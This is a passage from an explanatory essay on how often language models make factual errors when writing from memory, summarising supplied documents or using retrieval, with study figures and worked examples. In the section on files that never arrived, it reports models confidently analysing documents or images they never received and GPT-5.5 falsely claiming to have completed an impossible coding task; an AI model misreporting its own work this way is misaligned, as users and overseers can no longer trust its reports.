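A question in AA-Omniscience has one answer, and a summary makes many claims, any of which can fail it. Suppose a summary contains *n* claims and each has the same independent probability *p* of being wrong. The probability *q* that at least one of them is wrong is then

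*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which gives *p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

If each summary contains ten claims, a flagged rate of 10 percent corresponds to an error rate of about 1.05 percent per claim. Gemini 3 Pro's flagged rate of 13.6 percent corresponds to about 1.5 percent per claim.

Converting errors per summary to errors per claim can reverse a comparison for a single model. Vectara flagged over 10 percent of GPT-5's summaries, and a rate just over 10 percent per summary comes to about 1 percent per claim. In tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the thinking version of GPT-5 wrote long answers without search and got 1.1 to 3.7 percent of its factual claims wrong, depending on the kind of question. The per-claim rate for summaries is therefore slightly below the lowest rate from memory, whereas the published percentages would make GPT-5 seem at least two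 and a half times as reliable from memory as with an article in front of it.

The share of bad claims depends on how errors are spread across summaries. If each summary makes ten claims and 10 percent of summaries are flagged, one bad claim per flagged summary means that 1 percent of all claims are bad, and an average of three means 3 percent. Assuming that errors are independent gives a figure near the low end of what is possible. Errors tend to cluster when a model misunderstands a passage, so the true figure may be higher.

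Few publishers report error rates by claim and by response for the same answers, but OpenAI did for a sample of prompts representative of real use. In *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 card, 12.7 percent of o3's claims were incorrect and 22.0 percent of its responses contained at least one major error. For GPT-5 in thinking mode, the figures were 4.5 and 4.8 percent. GPT-5's error rate was therefore 65 percent lower than o3's when counting claims and 78 percent lower when counting responses.

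The o3 figures also show that estimating a per-response error rate from a per-claim rate can be badly inaccurate. o3's responses averaged roughly nine claims, and 12.7 percent of claims contained errors. If those errors were independent, about 70 percent of responses would contain at least one, more than three times the 22 percent that contained a major error. Some of that gap must come from minor errors, which count only toward the 70 percent, and some may come from errors clustering in the same responses, but the published numbers don't separate the two effects.

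The tests also differ in what counts as an error. Vectara's prompt forbids the model to infer anything or use its own knowledge, so a strict checker should flag the correct but unsourced "2016" in the Goldsmith summary and pass the flood report's wrong cost for a barrier. OpenAI's grader looks claims up on the web, which would tend to reverse both verdicts. Neither method does much to detect omissions.

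Finally, error rates on tests of memory depend heavily on the questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 in thinking mode answered 40 percent incorrectly without web access. When OpenAI asked the same model for long answers about broad concepts, also without web access, 1.1 percent of its claims were wrong. A quiz may include obscure facts, whereas a model writing an essay chooses its own facts and can keep to widely known ones. Open generation, as the usual advice means it, is mostly writing of this kind. A quiz's error rate therefore overstates how often a report written from memory will be wrong, unless the user needs the kind of obscure detail found in quizzes.

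### The same requests with and without sources

Most of these problems disappear if the same model gets the same prompts once with sources and once without, and the same grader counts the errors. OpenAI did this for the GPT-5 card, using web search in place of a supplied document. The prompts came from two public sets, LongFact and FActScore. LongFact contains requests for detailed answers about broad concepts or about specific objects, such as people and places. FActScore contains requests for biographies of notable people. A grading model, o3, listed the factual claims in each answer, and other copies of o3 checked them on the web in batches of ten.

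The figures below, in percent of claims, come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model and setting | Concepts | Objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking, no search | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 thinking, with search | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| o3, no search | 5.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |
| o3, with search | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 |

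Search lowered the error rate in all six comparisons, by an amount that depended on the subject. For o3, errors fell by about a quarter on concepts and by about three quarters on biographies, where the model has to produce dates, places and job titles for one particular person. GPT-5 showed the same pattern less strongly. With search, error rates were nearly equal across the three subjects, which suggests that sources remove most of the extra difficulty of obscure facts and that the remaining errors have some other cause.

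In the table, GPT-5 without search made fewer errors than o3 with search on all three sets, so a user of o3 without search would have gained more accuracy by switching to GPT-5 than by giving o3 access to sources. Premise 1 holds for a given model on a given request, but it does not imply that a summary by one model is more reliable than an essay by another, or that an organization with an old model and good documents is better off than one with a new model and none.

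This comparison deserves more weight than the leaderboards, but it also has weaknesses. The models date from 2025, and the grader was one of the models under test. OpenAI found that a similar grader, used on its sample of real traffic, agreed with people on 75 percent of claims. More importantly, searching for a source differs from being given one. A model that searches may find the wrong page, so the comparison could understate the benefit of attaching the right document. But a user's attachment may be out of date, and a search that returns several pages gives the model a chance to detect outdated information.

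A smaller comparison shows the same pattern with a much weaker effect. While building the FACTS Search test, Cheng and colleagues took simple questions and replaced the main subject with an indirect description, for example changing "the birthplace of John Lennon" to "the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". Gemini models of the time answered 30 percent correctly without search and 38 percent with it. Even with web access, the model still has to work out which facts it needs and find them.

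Counts of individual items from other studies are consistent with this, although they compare different tasks. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) tested models on analysing supplied data, including company filings and hospital records, and reports the share of their findings that contained information the data could not have supplied. The share was zero for most models, and no model averaged as much as 5 percent. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 4.1 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.9 percent. In one recurring case, a database query had cut off a patient's list of medicines, and models added drugs that people with that diagnosis usually take. These figures exclude other errors, such as misreading a number in the data.

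Error rates are far higher when models write references from memory. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten models asked for academic citations and found that the share of fabricated references ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Citations are an unusually hard test because the authors, title, year and journal must all be exactly right. GPT-5-mini may have done better partly because it attempted fewer references. Given the same prompts, it produced 3,555, while eight of the other models each produced between 5,393 and 9,117.

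Supplying a given model with sources reduces its errors, greatly when the request calls for exact details and modestly when it calls for general explanation. A recent model can write a page on how flood barriers work from memory with little loss of accuracy, but without the records it is much more likely to misstate how often a particular pumping station failed in 2019.

### Why recall fails

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical explanation for this pattern. It begins with a test in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong open-weight model, for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn.

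Their argument treats writing as a harder version of sorting true statements from false ones. Take a set of plausible statements, divided into valid ones *V* and errors *E*. Now mix valid statements from the training text with an equal number of random errors, and use the language model to sort them. Anything to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, counts as valid. Write err<sub>IIV</sub> for the share it sorts wrongly (IIV stands for "Is It Valid") and err for the probability that the model produces an error when it writes. Kalai and colleagues prove that

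err ≥ 2 · err<sub>IIV</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The middle term is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text, and Kalai and colleagues expect it to be small after the first stage of training. When both terms are small, a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will write false ones at about twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements.

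For most subjects, a model can learn a pattern that separates correct statements from errors. Spelling follows rules, for example, so a model that has seen enough examples can recognize "Greatings" as a misspelling. But nothing about a person's name or job indicates their birthday, so the model depends on having seen the date in training. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had earlier worked out a rule of thumb for such facts. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once there, a model should get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong after the first stage of training. The reasoning comes from a method for estimating unseen species. If a collector has seen many species only once, there are probably many more that the collector has not seen, and the same applies to facts in the training text.

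A bound of this kind fits what OpenAI measured. Details of one person's life, like birthdays, appear in few texts, while a general concept appears in thousands that all agree. The bound also explains why a document helps most with biographies. The document puts the rare fact into the context, so the model doesn't need to have memorized it.

The bound applies to a model that has only learned to predict text. Further training could teach it to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers score models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and refusing earns zero, so guessing is worthwhile even when *p* is small. If a benchmark also subtracts a point for each wrong answer, guessing earns *p*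 − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is positive only if the guess is more likely right than wrong. AA-Omniscience's net score works roughly this way.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini declined 1 percent of the questions, answered 24 percent correctly and got 75 percent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent, answered 22 percent correctly and got 26 percent wrong. A ranking by accuracy would place o4-mini first, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

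Models also make errors when they know the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models had to choose which of two scientists fitted a description. Separate questions tested whether the model knew the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that made the right one possible. One version of Claude answered both correctly for 76 percent of the items, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19 percent of those. Items where it knew both facts accounted for about 61 percent of all its errors. Across the study, at most 5.5 percent of errors came from items where the model knew neither fact. The items were designed to require a comparison, so the proportions may be different for a simple question about a date. But a model that can fail to use a fact it learned in training may also fail to use one in a document it is given.

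A model can make errors even when the question contains everything needed to check the answer. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The correct answer is one, and missing training text does not explain the error.

A model trained to attempt every question may still guess when a user attaches a file that doesn't contain the answer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measured how often models invented plausible answers to questions about documents they had been given. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 1.19 percent, while some much larger models exceeded 25 percent. Models that were good at finding information in the documents could still invent answers at a high rate, so finding information and avoiding invention are partly separate abilities.

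Error rates were much worse with longer material. At 128,000 tokens, or roughly 96,000 words, the lowest error rate rose to 3.19 percent, and only five of the 26 models tested stayed below 10 percent, while none did at 200,000 tokens. The 20-page flood report would be perhaps 13,000 tokens long, but a council that attached ten years of inspection records could easily reach 128,000 or 200,000.

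## Why models misreport text they have been given

Models misreport even documents they have been given, for reasons ranging from interference by training knowledge to files that never reached the model.

### Training knowledge overrides the input

When the supplied text conflicts with what a model learned in training, the model may answer from either. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, studied this in 31 models with up to 32 billion weights, using prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" A model processes text through a series of layers, and they estimated after each layer how strongly it favoured Warsaw or London. In every family of models, a clear preference for one answer emerged only in the second half of the layers.

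Models gave the memorized answer instead of the one in the text about 30 percent of the time for capitals, 58 percent for official languages and 7 percent for company founders, which many of the smaller models had never learned. Larger models gave the memorized answer more often, presumably because they have memorized more facts. Rewording the question could change how often a model relied on memory by as much as 95 percentage points. When a passage of about 120 tokens elaborated on the false claim, all 31 models became more likely to follow the text. Models may therefore be more likely to misreport a fact that a document mentions once, without explanation, than one it discusses at length. But these prompts did not specify whether to answer from the text or from memory, so the percentages are a poor estimate of how often summaries contain errors.

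In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested models on a plain transformation task, turning data into sentences. They collected facts on Czech and Slovak subjects, then made a false version with other names and dates swapped in and a fictional version with invented ones. Nine open-weight models wrote up all three versions in four languages, and another model, Kimi K3, scored the results for faithfulness from 1 to 5.

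The average score was 4.49 for true data, 4.46 for fictional data and 4.44 for false data. Even the small gap of 0.05 between true and false data may come from the judge, Kimi K3. It scored higher than human annotators did, by 0.35 points on true data and 0.16 on false data, and the difference of 0.19 between those two figures is several times the gap. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the gap was 0.18, but its scores agreed much less well with the annotators' scores.

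Models did override the data in individual cases. When the data gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true date. A reader who knows Czech history would probably not notice the change, because they expect to see 1620. Here the model corrected a planted error, but the same behaviour would do harm if the document contained new information, such as a revised dosage or an amended notice period, and the model restored the old value.

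Training knowledge also affects how well a model handles a text that doesn't contradict that knowledge. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) used the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with fictitious ones. The replacements kept the logic intact, so casualties still added up to the stated total and events stayed in order. Each article had ten fictitious versions and 12 questions.

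All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions when a question required reasoning and the replacements changed its answer. The largest drop, 15.7 points, was for a small model on questions that called for inference. Some models also scored lower on plain extraction, including GPT-OSS-20B, which dropped 7 points. But when models failed a question about a fictitious text, they rarely gave the real-world answer. Familiarity seems to help models follow a text more than it leads them to answer from memory. This matters when choosing a model based on tests built from Wikipedia, because a company's internal documents are closer to the fictitious versions.

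Overriding was far more common in *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025), a test with 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. The researchers assembled 920 pairs of documents, with one in each pair giving the medically correct answer and the other giving the opposite, and told models to answer from the document supplied. When GPT-4o had only the wrong document, it contradicted the text and gave the medically correct answer 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent of the time that it contradicted the text when it had only the right document.

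That asymmetry suggests that GPT-4o was using its medical knowledge rather than misreading. Llama 3.1 8B contradicted incorrect documents in 38 percent of cases and correct ones in 30 percent, which looks much more like misreading. Both models are old, and some documents may have stated their position less clearly than others, so current rates could be quite different.

The results of Kochelka and Zhang are compatible because the tasks differ. Putting a date into a sentence doesn't require judging whether the date is correct, but "Can coffee help you lose weight?" is a question about the world even when the instruction tells the model to answer from a document. Sun and colleagues found the same contrast between copying and drawing inferences. Asking "What does this leaflet claim about coffee?" should therefore be safer than asking whether the claim is true, though neither experiment tested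 that wording.

Zhang and colleagues count it as a strength when a model does not follow a wrong document. This helps a patient who wants advice, but it is an error when a researcher is cataloguing what health leaflets claim, so no single balance between memory and context would suit both.

### Length and clutter

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, the study by the AI vendor Kamiwaza that found more invented answers in longer inputs, also measured how well models found facts. A program used templates to generate the documents from a database of simulated people and organizations, so every question had a known answer. Some questions asked for a fact in a single document. Others tested for invented answers by asking about someone who was not in any document, or about a database field that a document left out.

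The table gives results for six of the 35 open-weight models, in percent, each at its best settings.

| Model | Facts found, 32,000 tokens | Answers invented, 32,000 | Answers invented, 128,000 | Answers invented, 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7 | 1.2 | 3.2 | not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5 | 3.4 | 12.4 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2 | 49.5 | 56.7 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.6 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
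| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7 | 28.1 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B found facts about equally well, but Llama invented answers to half of the trap questions, while GLM 4.5 Air did so for one in thirty. A buyer who tested both models only on questions with answers in the documents would see almost no difference. GLM 4.6 looked dependable up to 128,000 tokens but invented answers to about 70 percent of the trap questions at 200,000.

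Scores fell most on questions that required combining several documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B scored 93 percent on these questions with 32,000 tokens but 61 percent with 200,000. At 200,000 tokens, it still found 82 percent of single facts.

A likely reason for missed facts is the way attention works. At each step, an attention mechanism gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose one relevant token scores higher than each of *n* irrelevant tokens by a margin *m*. Its weight is then

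*e*<sup>*m*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*m*</sup> + *n*).

With a margin of 10, the relevant token gets about 41 percent of the weight when there are 32,000 other tokens, 15 percent when there are 128,000, and 10 percent when there are 200,000. A passage can therefore lose influence as the text around it grows, even if the passage itself stays the same. This calculation doesn't predict an error rate, because real models run many such mechanisms in parallel and can learn larger margins.

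Dilution alone does not explain why models invent details. To say that a document does not give someone's date of birth, a model has to establish that the date appears nowhere in the context. Kalai and colleagues also argue that training usually rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. The Kamiwaza results fit this account, since a model's family predicted invention better than its size did, which points to differences in training.

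A common precaution is to set the temperature to zero, which minimizes the randomness in choosing each word. That gave the best overall accuracy in 60 percent of the configurations, but in 53 percent a higher temperature gave fewer invented answers. At zero, some models also repeated text endlessly on long inputs. Shortening the input looks like the better precaution. For a question about pump failures in 2019, that means attaching the records for 2019 instead of ten years of them.

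A reader can't tell from an answer alone whether the model invented it. For example, a model might supply a plausible inspection date for a pump whose record has no date.

### Reasoning that goes beyond the text

A model can find the right passage and still draw a conclusion that the passage doesn't support. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) asked ten models to answer questions step by step, using only the supplied passages and citing them. Some questions required linking facts from several Wikipedia passages, and others were logic problems from exams. The researchers grouped tens of thousands of criticisms of individual steps into eight kinds of error. The examples below come from their collection, mostly from small models.

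| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Groundedness violation | No passage says where the director Mario Bava died. The model settles on Rome because his film is Italian and a passage mentions an embassy there. |
| Contradiction | The passage says the French won at Borodino. The model says the Russians did. |
| Confusion | The passage gives different Dutch and Finnish words for a type of college. The model uses the Dutch word for both countries. |
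| Evidence neglect | The passage says when the Circus Maximus was built. The model says the references do not mention it. |
| Reversed reasoning | A group must unite to influence legislation. The model makes the inability to unite the requirement. |
| Wrong argument reading | An alliance fought against Napoleon. The model makes him a member of it. |
| Rule violation | A puzzle rules out Canada for Berto. The model sends him to Canada. |
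| Overreaching claim | "Almost all" advances in genetics raise ethical dilemmas. The model says every advance does. |

Human annotators then judged 437 of these chains of reasoning and found 29 to 49 percent of the steps faulty, depending on the source of the questions. That share is much higher than a normal sample would give, because Pham and colleagues had chosen chains on which automatic judges disagreed. The types of error are more informative than the overall share. On the Wikipedia questions, 46 percent of the faulty steps were groundedness violations, in which the model added something that no passage supported.

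In the Bava example, the model correctly noted that the references do not say where he died, then reasoned that the question must imply Rome. It treated the request as evidence that an answer existed. People also do this in exams, where it often works. A model may make the same mistake when a council officer asks "Why did the pump fail in March?" and the report records the failure but gives no cause.

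Invented reasons are especially easy to miss because they connect facts that are both true. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study using simulated primary care records, one model-written summary gave "worsening control" as the reason for a decision to raise a patient's diabetes medication. The record did show an increase, but the reason was that the patient had tolerated the starting dose of metformin. The repeat blood test that would have measured control had not yet been done. A checker who looked only for the dose change would have missed the invented reason.

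Reasoning at greater length can make these errors more likely. If each step independently had a 2 percent chance of adding an unsupported claim, a ten-step chain would have an 18 percent chance of containing at least one, and a fifty-step chain would have a 64 percent chance. In later steps, the model then builds on that claim as if it came from the document.

Training may also contribute. Developers often train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers, but a correct answer is weak evidence of faithful reasoning. In GRACE, 49.5 percent of the reasoning chains with at least one faulty step still reached the right answer. One model was asked to name the main airport in the city where a footballer's team is based. It correctly answered Arlanda, but it filled a gap in the passages with its own knowledge that Bromma is a district of Stockholm. Rewarding the correct answer also rewards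 this use of knowledge from outside the passages.

Pham and colleagues tested the effect on small models. After training on final answers alone, a model with 1.7 billion weights improved from 17.7 to 39.1 on the Wikipedia questions, but the faithfulness of its steps, as judged by another model, fell from 67.7 to 63.6 percent. A model with 8 billion weights lost about two points of faithfulness, and one with 4 billion was almost unchanged. When the researchers also rewarded faithful steps, both accuracy and faithfulness rose at all three sizes. The loss therefore results from what developers reward, and they can avoid it.

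Longer reasoning also gives a model room to correct itself. In one problem, a man sells a bicycle "knowing very little about its condition", and the model at first treated this as meeting a definition of fraud that required him to know of a defect. In its next step, it pointed out the difference and reversed its reading. Pham and colleagues did not compare long chains with short ones, so it is unclear which effect is larger. The risks may plausibly explain why strong reasoning models did not lead Vectara's summary ranking, but this has not been established.

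### Lost qualifiers

Changing "almost all" to "every" is a small edit that greatly changes the meaning. Pham and colleagues define an overreaching claim as a conclusion stronger than the premises support, such as one that turns a possibility into a certainty. Overreaching claims made up 34 percent of the faulty steps that annotators found on the logic problems, tied for the most common kind. In a larger set of about 11,000 faulty steps, which a model had flagged and sorted, 24 percent were overreaching claims and 28 percent were rule violations, which include overlooking a stated exception. Exam questions often depend on exactly these words, so the shares would probably be lower for ordinary documents.

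Summaries are especially likely to drop qualifiers. A summary has to cut words, and a sentence usually stays grammatical and sounds more confident without "almost", "in most cases" or "up to four metres". A reader can't tell from the shortened sentence that a limit is missing. The model's training may also contribute, because a general statement is often a more common sequence of words than the same statement with an unusual restriction, but none of these experiments isolates that effect.

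The resulting error has nearly the same wording as its source, so a quick search can miss it, as with the flood barrier's four-metre limit. The difference between "almost all" and "every" may not matter to a general reader, but someone reading a contract or a drug label may have opened it to find the exception.

### Omission

Models can reproduce short inputs almost completely. In the experiment by Kochelka and colleagues, each input contained one to nine facts, and the models had to include all of them. The two largest models left something out in at most 0.5 percent of their outputs, and the smallest in 7 to 10 percent. Omission is a much bigger problem when the input is long and the model has to decide what matters.

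The best evidence comes from medicine. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports on summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Of those written by GPT-4, 47 percent omitted clinically relevant information, 42 percent contained hallucinations and 10 percent contained inaccuracies. The omissions were mostly in the physical examination findings and the history of the complaint, while the hallucinations and inaccuracies were mostly in the treatment plan. A clinician who checked only the plan, the part that leads to action, would have missed most of the omissions. The average error scored 0.57 on a harm scale that runs to 7, and only three errors had the potential for permanent harm or worse. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these rates are out of date, but it is still useful for a checker to know that omissions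 and other errors tended to occur in different parts of the summary.

Physicians also leave things out of summaries. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* describes a comparison of summaries of 100 hospital stays. Those by language models had more omissions and inaccuracies than those by physicians, but hallucinations were about equally common in both. One proposed explanation for the physicians' hallucinations is that they knew things nobody had yet written in the notes. Their additions would then have been true but unfaithful to the notes, like the year in the Goldsmith summary.

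Some omissions happen before the model writes anything. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an early tool at UC San Diego Health, built into its Epic medical records software. The tool sent GPT-4 only discharge summaries and notes by emergency and clinic physicians, with a limit of 8,192 tokens for input and output combined. GPT-4 therefore could not include a detail that only a nurse had recorded.

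A more recent Epic tool, IP Insights, shows how large this gap can be. Bodanki and colleagues examined 706 summaries it had produced in a seven-hospital system. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool used on average 5.8 percent of a patient's available notes. Hospital notes repeat one another heavily, and many have no bearing on the current stay, so the summaries weren't necessarily missing 94 percent of the important information. But if an allergy appears only in an unused note, improving the model's writing won't put it in the summary.

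When the tool summarized the same record twice, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9 percent of 385 pairs. If the instruction and the record settled what a summary must include, both summaries should contain the same facts. Some of the variation may come from invented details, but at least part of it probably comes from choices about content that the request leaves open.

IP Insights also made unsupported claims. An automatic detector split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 small claims and flagged 11.8 percent of them as hallucinations, or about seven in a typical summary of 60 claims. The detector had agreed with physicians on 97 percent of 295 claims, but these came from only five summaries. Even if every disagreement had been a false alarm, the hallucination rate would still be close to 9 percent.

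Having the model review its own summary is only a partial remedy, because Fu and colleagues found that models are weak at noticing deletions. The reader usually sees no sign that anything was omitted.

The exception is when the model comments on the gap. In the Circus Maximus example, it wrote that the references gave no construction date, although one of them did. This is arguably worse than omitting the date without comment, because it gives a reader who might have looked for the date a reason not to.

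### Files that never arrived

Sometimes the model has no source text. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay Hetzscholdt credits to the model Claude, lists several ways this happens. An upload fails, a PDF is a scanned image with no readable text, or a link leads to a login page. Often the software gives no warning. The model then receives a request to summarize "the attached quarterly report", perhaps with a file name, and predicts what such a summary would contain. Quarterly reports are similar enough that the result can be convincing.

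OpenAI measured a version of this by removing images from prompts that asked about them. Hetzscholdt reports that o3 still answered confidently in 86.7 percent of cases, and GPT-5 in 9 percent. The improvement shows that training can largely suppress the behaviour, at least for images. Hetzscholdt also cites a later external test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29 percent of samples. That is a related form of dishonest reporting, but the tasks are too different for GPT-5's 9 percent and GPT-5.5's 29 percent to show a trend.

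When a model summarizes a file it never received, the summary is full of statements typical of that kind of document, such as rising costs and a cautious outlook, and has few unusual details. A user can quickly expose the problem by asking for a few exact quotations with page numbers and comparing them with the file. The problem is harder to notice when the model receives only part of the file. If the software cuts off a 60-page contract after page 40, everything in the summary may be correct and the quotations will all match, but the termination clause on page 52 will be missing.

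### Which check finds which error

A support check can find the restored date, the invented inspection date, the lost qualifier, the made-up reason for a dose increase and the summary of a missing file. For the dose increase, the checker has to look up the reason separately from the increase itself. If a model answers a health question with a bare "yes" or "no" that contradicts the leaflet it was given, the checker can find the error only by reading the leaflet.

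Only a coverage check against the complete original finds the missing examination result, the allergy in an unused note or the clause on page 52. If a clinician compares a summary with only the few notes that the tool selected, the coverage may look excellent even if the summary omits something from the other notes. Detecting a false claim that something is missing, as in the Circus Maximus example, also requires searching the whole original.

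Neither check finds an error that was already in the source. HIT Consultant describes an experiment in which researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, took real discharge notes, added one false recommendation to each, and tested nine models on them. One note gave a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus the unsafe advice to drink cold milk, and several models repeated it as ordinary guidance.

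Mahmud Omar, the study's first author, suggests in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* using such notes to measure how often a model "passes on a lie". A model that left out the cold milk recommendation without saying so would do well by that measure. But its summary of the note would be incomplete, and the physician responsible would not learn that a patient had received dangerous advice. The model would do better to report the recommendation and add a separate warning that it appears unsafe. The physician could check the report against the note but would need medical knowledge to judge the warning.

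## Retrieval, where the system finds its own sources

A user who has no document can let the system look for one. If someone asks how often a pumping station failed in 2019, a chatbot with web search might find the council's minutes, put them in its context and answer with a link to them. The model is reworking a text, much as in a transformation task, but the user has neither chosen nor read the minutes.

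### From question to cited answer

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, published two years before ChatGPT's release, Lewis and Perez (2020) combined a trained model with a searchable store of text. They wanted to fix three weaknesses: models could not use the facts in their weights precisely, could not show where a statement came from, and were hard to update. The combined system set new records on three question-answering tests and produced more specific and factual text than a model without the store.

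A typical system now works in five steps:

1. The system turns the user's question into a query, which may be search terms or an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.
2. It searches the web or a database for the closest matches.
3. It selects a few documents or passages and puts them in the context.
4. The model writes an answer, using those passages and its training knowledge.
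5. The system attaches citations, either during the writing or afterwards.

Any of these steps can go wrong. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked the legal research tool Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge had decided. It probably retrieved this case because the plaintiff's name was Luther and the short court order used the word "judge" nine times, which put its embedding close to that of the question. A similarity search finds a closest match even when nothing in the database answers the question, and the model presented this match as an answer.

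Deep research agents, which produce long reports with citations, repeat the search many times. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes this loop as having three actions. A search returns titles, addresses and snippets, a fetch returns the text of one page, and a stop ends the loop. The agent collects a pool of documents *D* and then writes a report *r* = *f*(*q*, *D*), where *q* is the request. The user supplies only *q*, whereas in a transformation task the user also supplies *D*.

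### When the search misses the answer

A search can return pages on the right subject that don't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a way to identify these cases. A question has sufficient context if some answer is plausible given the retrieved text. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, and a text can be sufficient but wrong.

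Models declined to answer fewer questions when they were given retrieved text. The share declined fell from 100 to 19 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84 to 52 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 34 to 31 percent for GPT-4o. Much of that drop is intended, since retrieval is meant to supply answers. But when the retrieved text was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

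The models also answered correctly in 35 to 62 percent of those cases. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, and on yes-or-no questions a guess had an even chance of being right. In other cases the text supplied part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. Like the year 2016 in the Goldsmith summary, these answers are true, but a reader cannot confirm them from the retrieved text. A system that declined to answer whenever the context was insufficient would withhold them. Joren and colleagues therefore used both a sufficiency rating and the model's confidence to decide when to answer, which raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10 percent. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

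### Four things to check

Suppose the chatbot replies that the pumping station failed twice in 2019 and links to a page. A reader has four questions to settle before relying on that claim.

| Question | What the reader has to do | If the user had attached the document |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited source exist? | Open the link | The user already has it |
| Does it say this? | Find the passage and compare | The same support check |
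| Is it reliable? | Judge its author, date and purpose, perhaps against other sources | The user chose it, well or badly |
| Did the answer leave out contrary evidence? | Search again independently | A coverage check finds omissions from the document, but not evidence elsewhere |

Only "Does it say this?" is the check that makes an attached document useful.

### Does the source exist?

Retrieval does not guarantee a real link, because a model can still write an address from memory or garble one it has found. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the addresses that ten models and agents cited in answers to research questions, and found that 5 to 18 percent did not open. It classed a dead address as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By that test, 3 to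 13 percent of all the cited addresses were invented, though some may have belonged to real pages that the archive never saved.

The two deep research agents invented 10.7 percent of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8 percent for the eight models with ordinary search. Most of that difference came from Google's agent, which invented 13.3 percent, while OpenAI's invented 3.5 percent. Google's agent cited about 113 addresses per request, so a typical report contained about 15 that had probably never existed.

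Invented links can also harm the supposed publisher. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Some answers linked to nonexistent pages on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK told the EBU that readers might conclude NRK had quietly removed coverage of a polarizing subject.

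This is the easiest of the four problems to fix, because a program can open links. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool, confirmed dead links fell below 1 percent for all three. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20 percent of addresses, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. Newer models also do better without the tool. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found one failed link in 2,159 for GPT-5.4.

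### Does the source say this?

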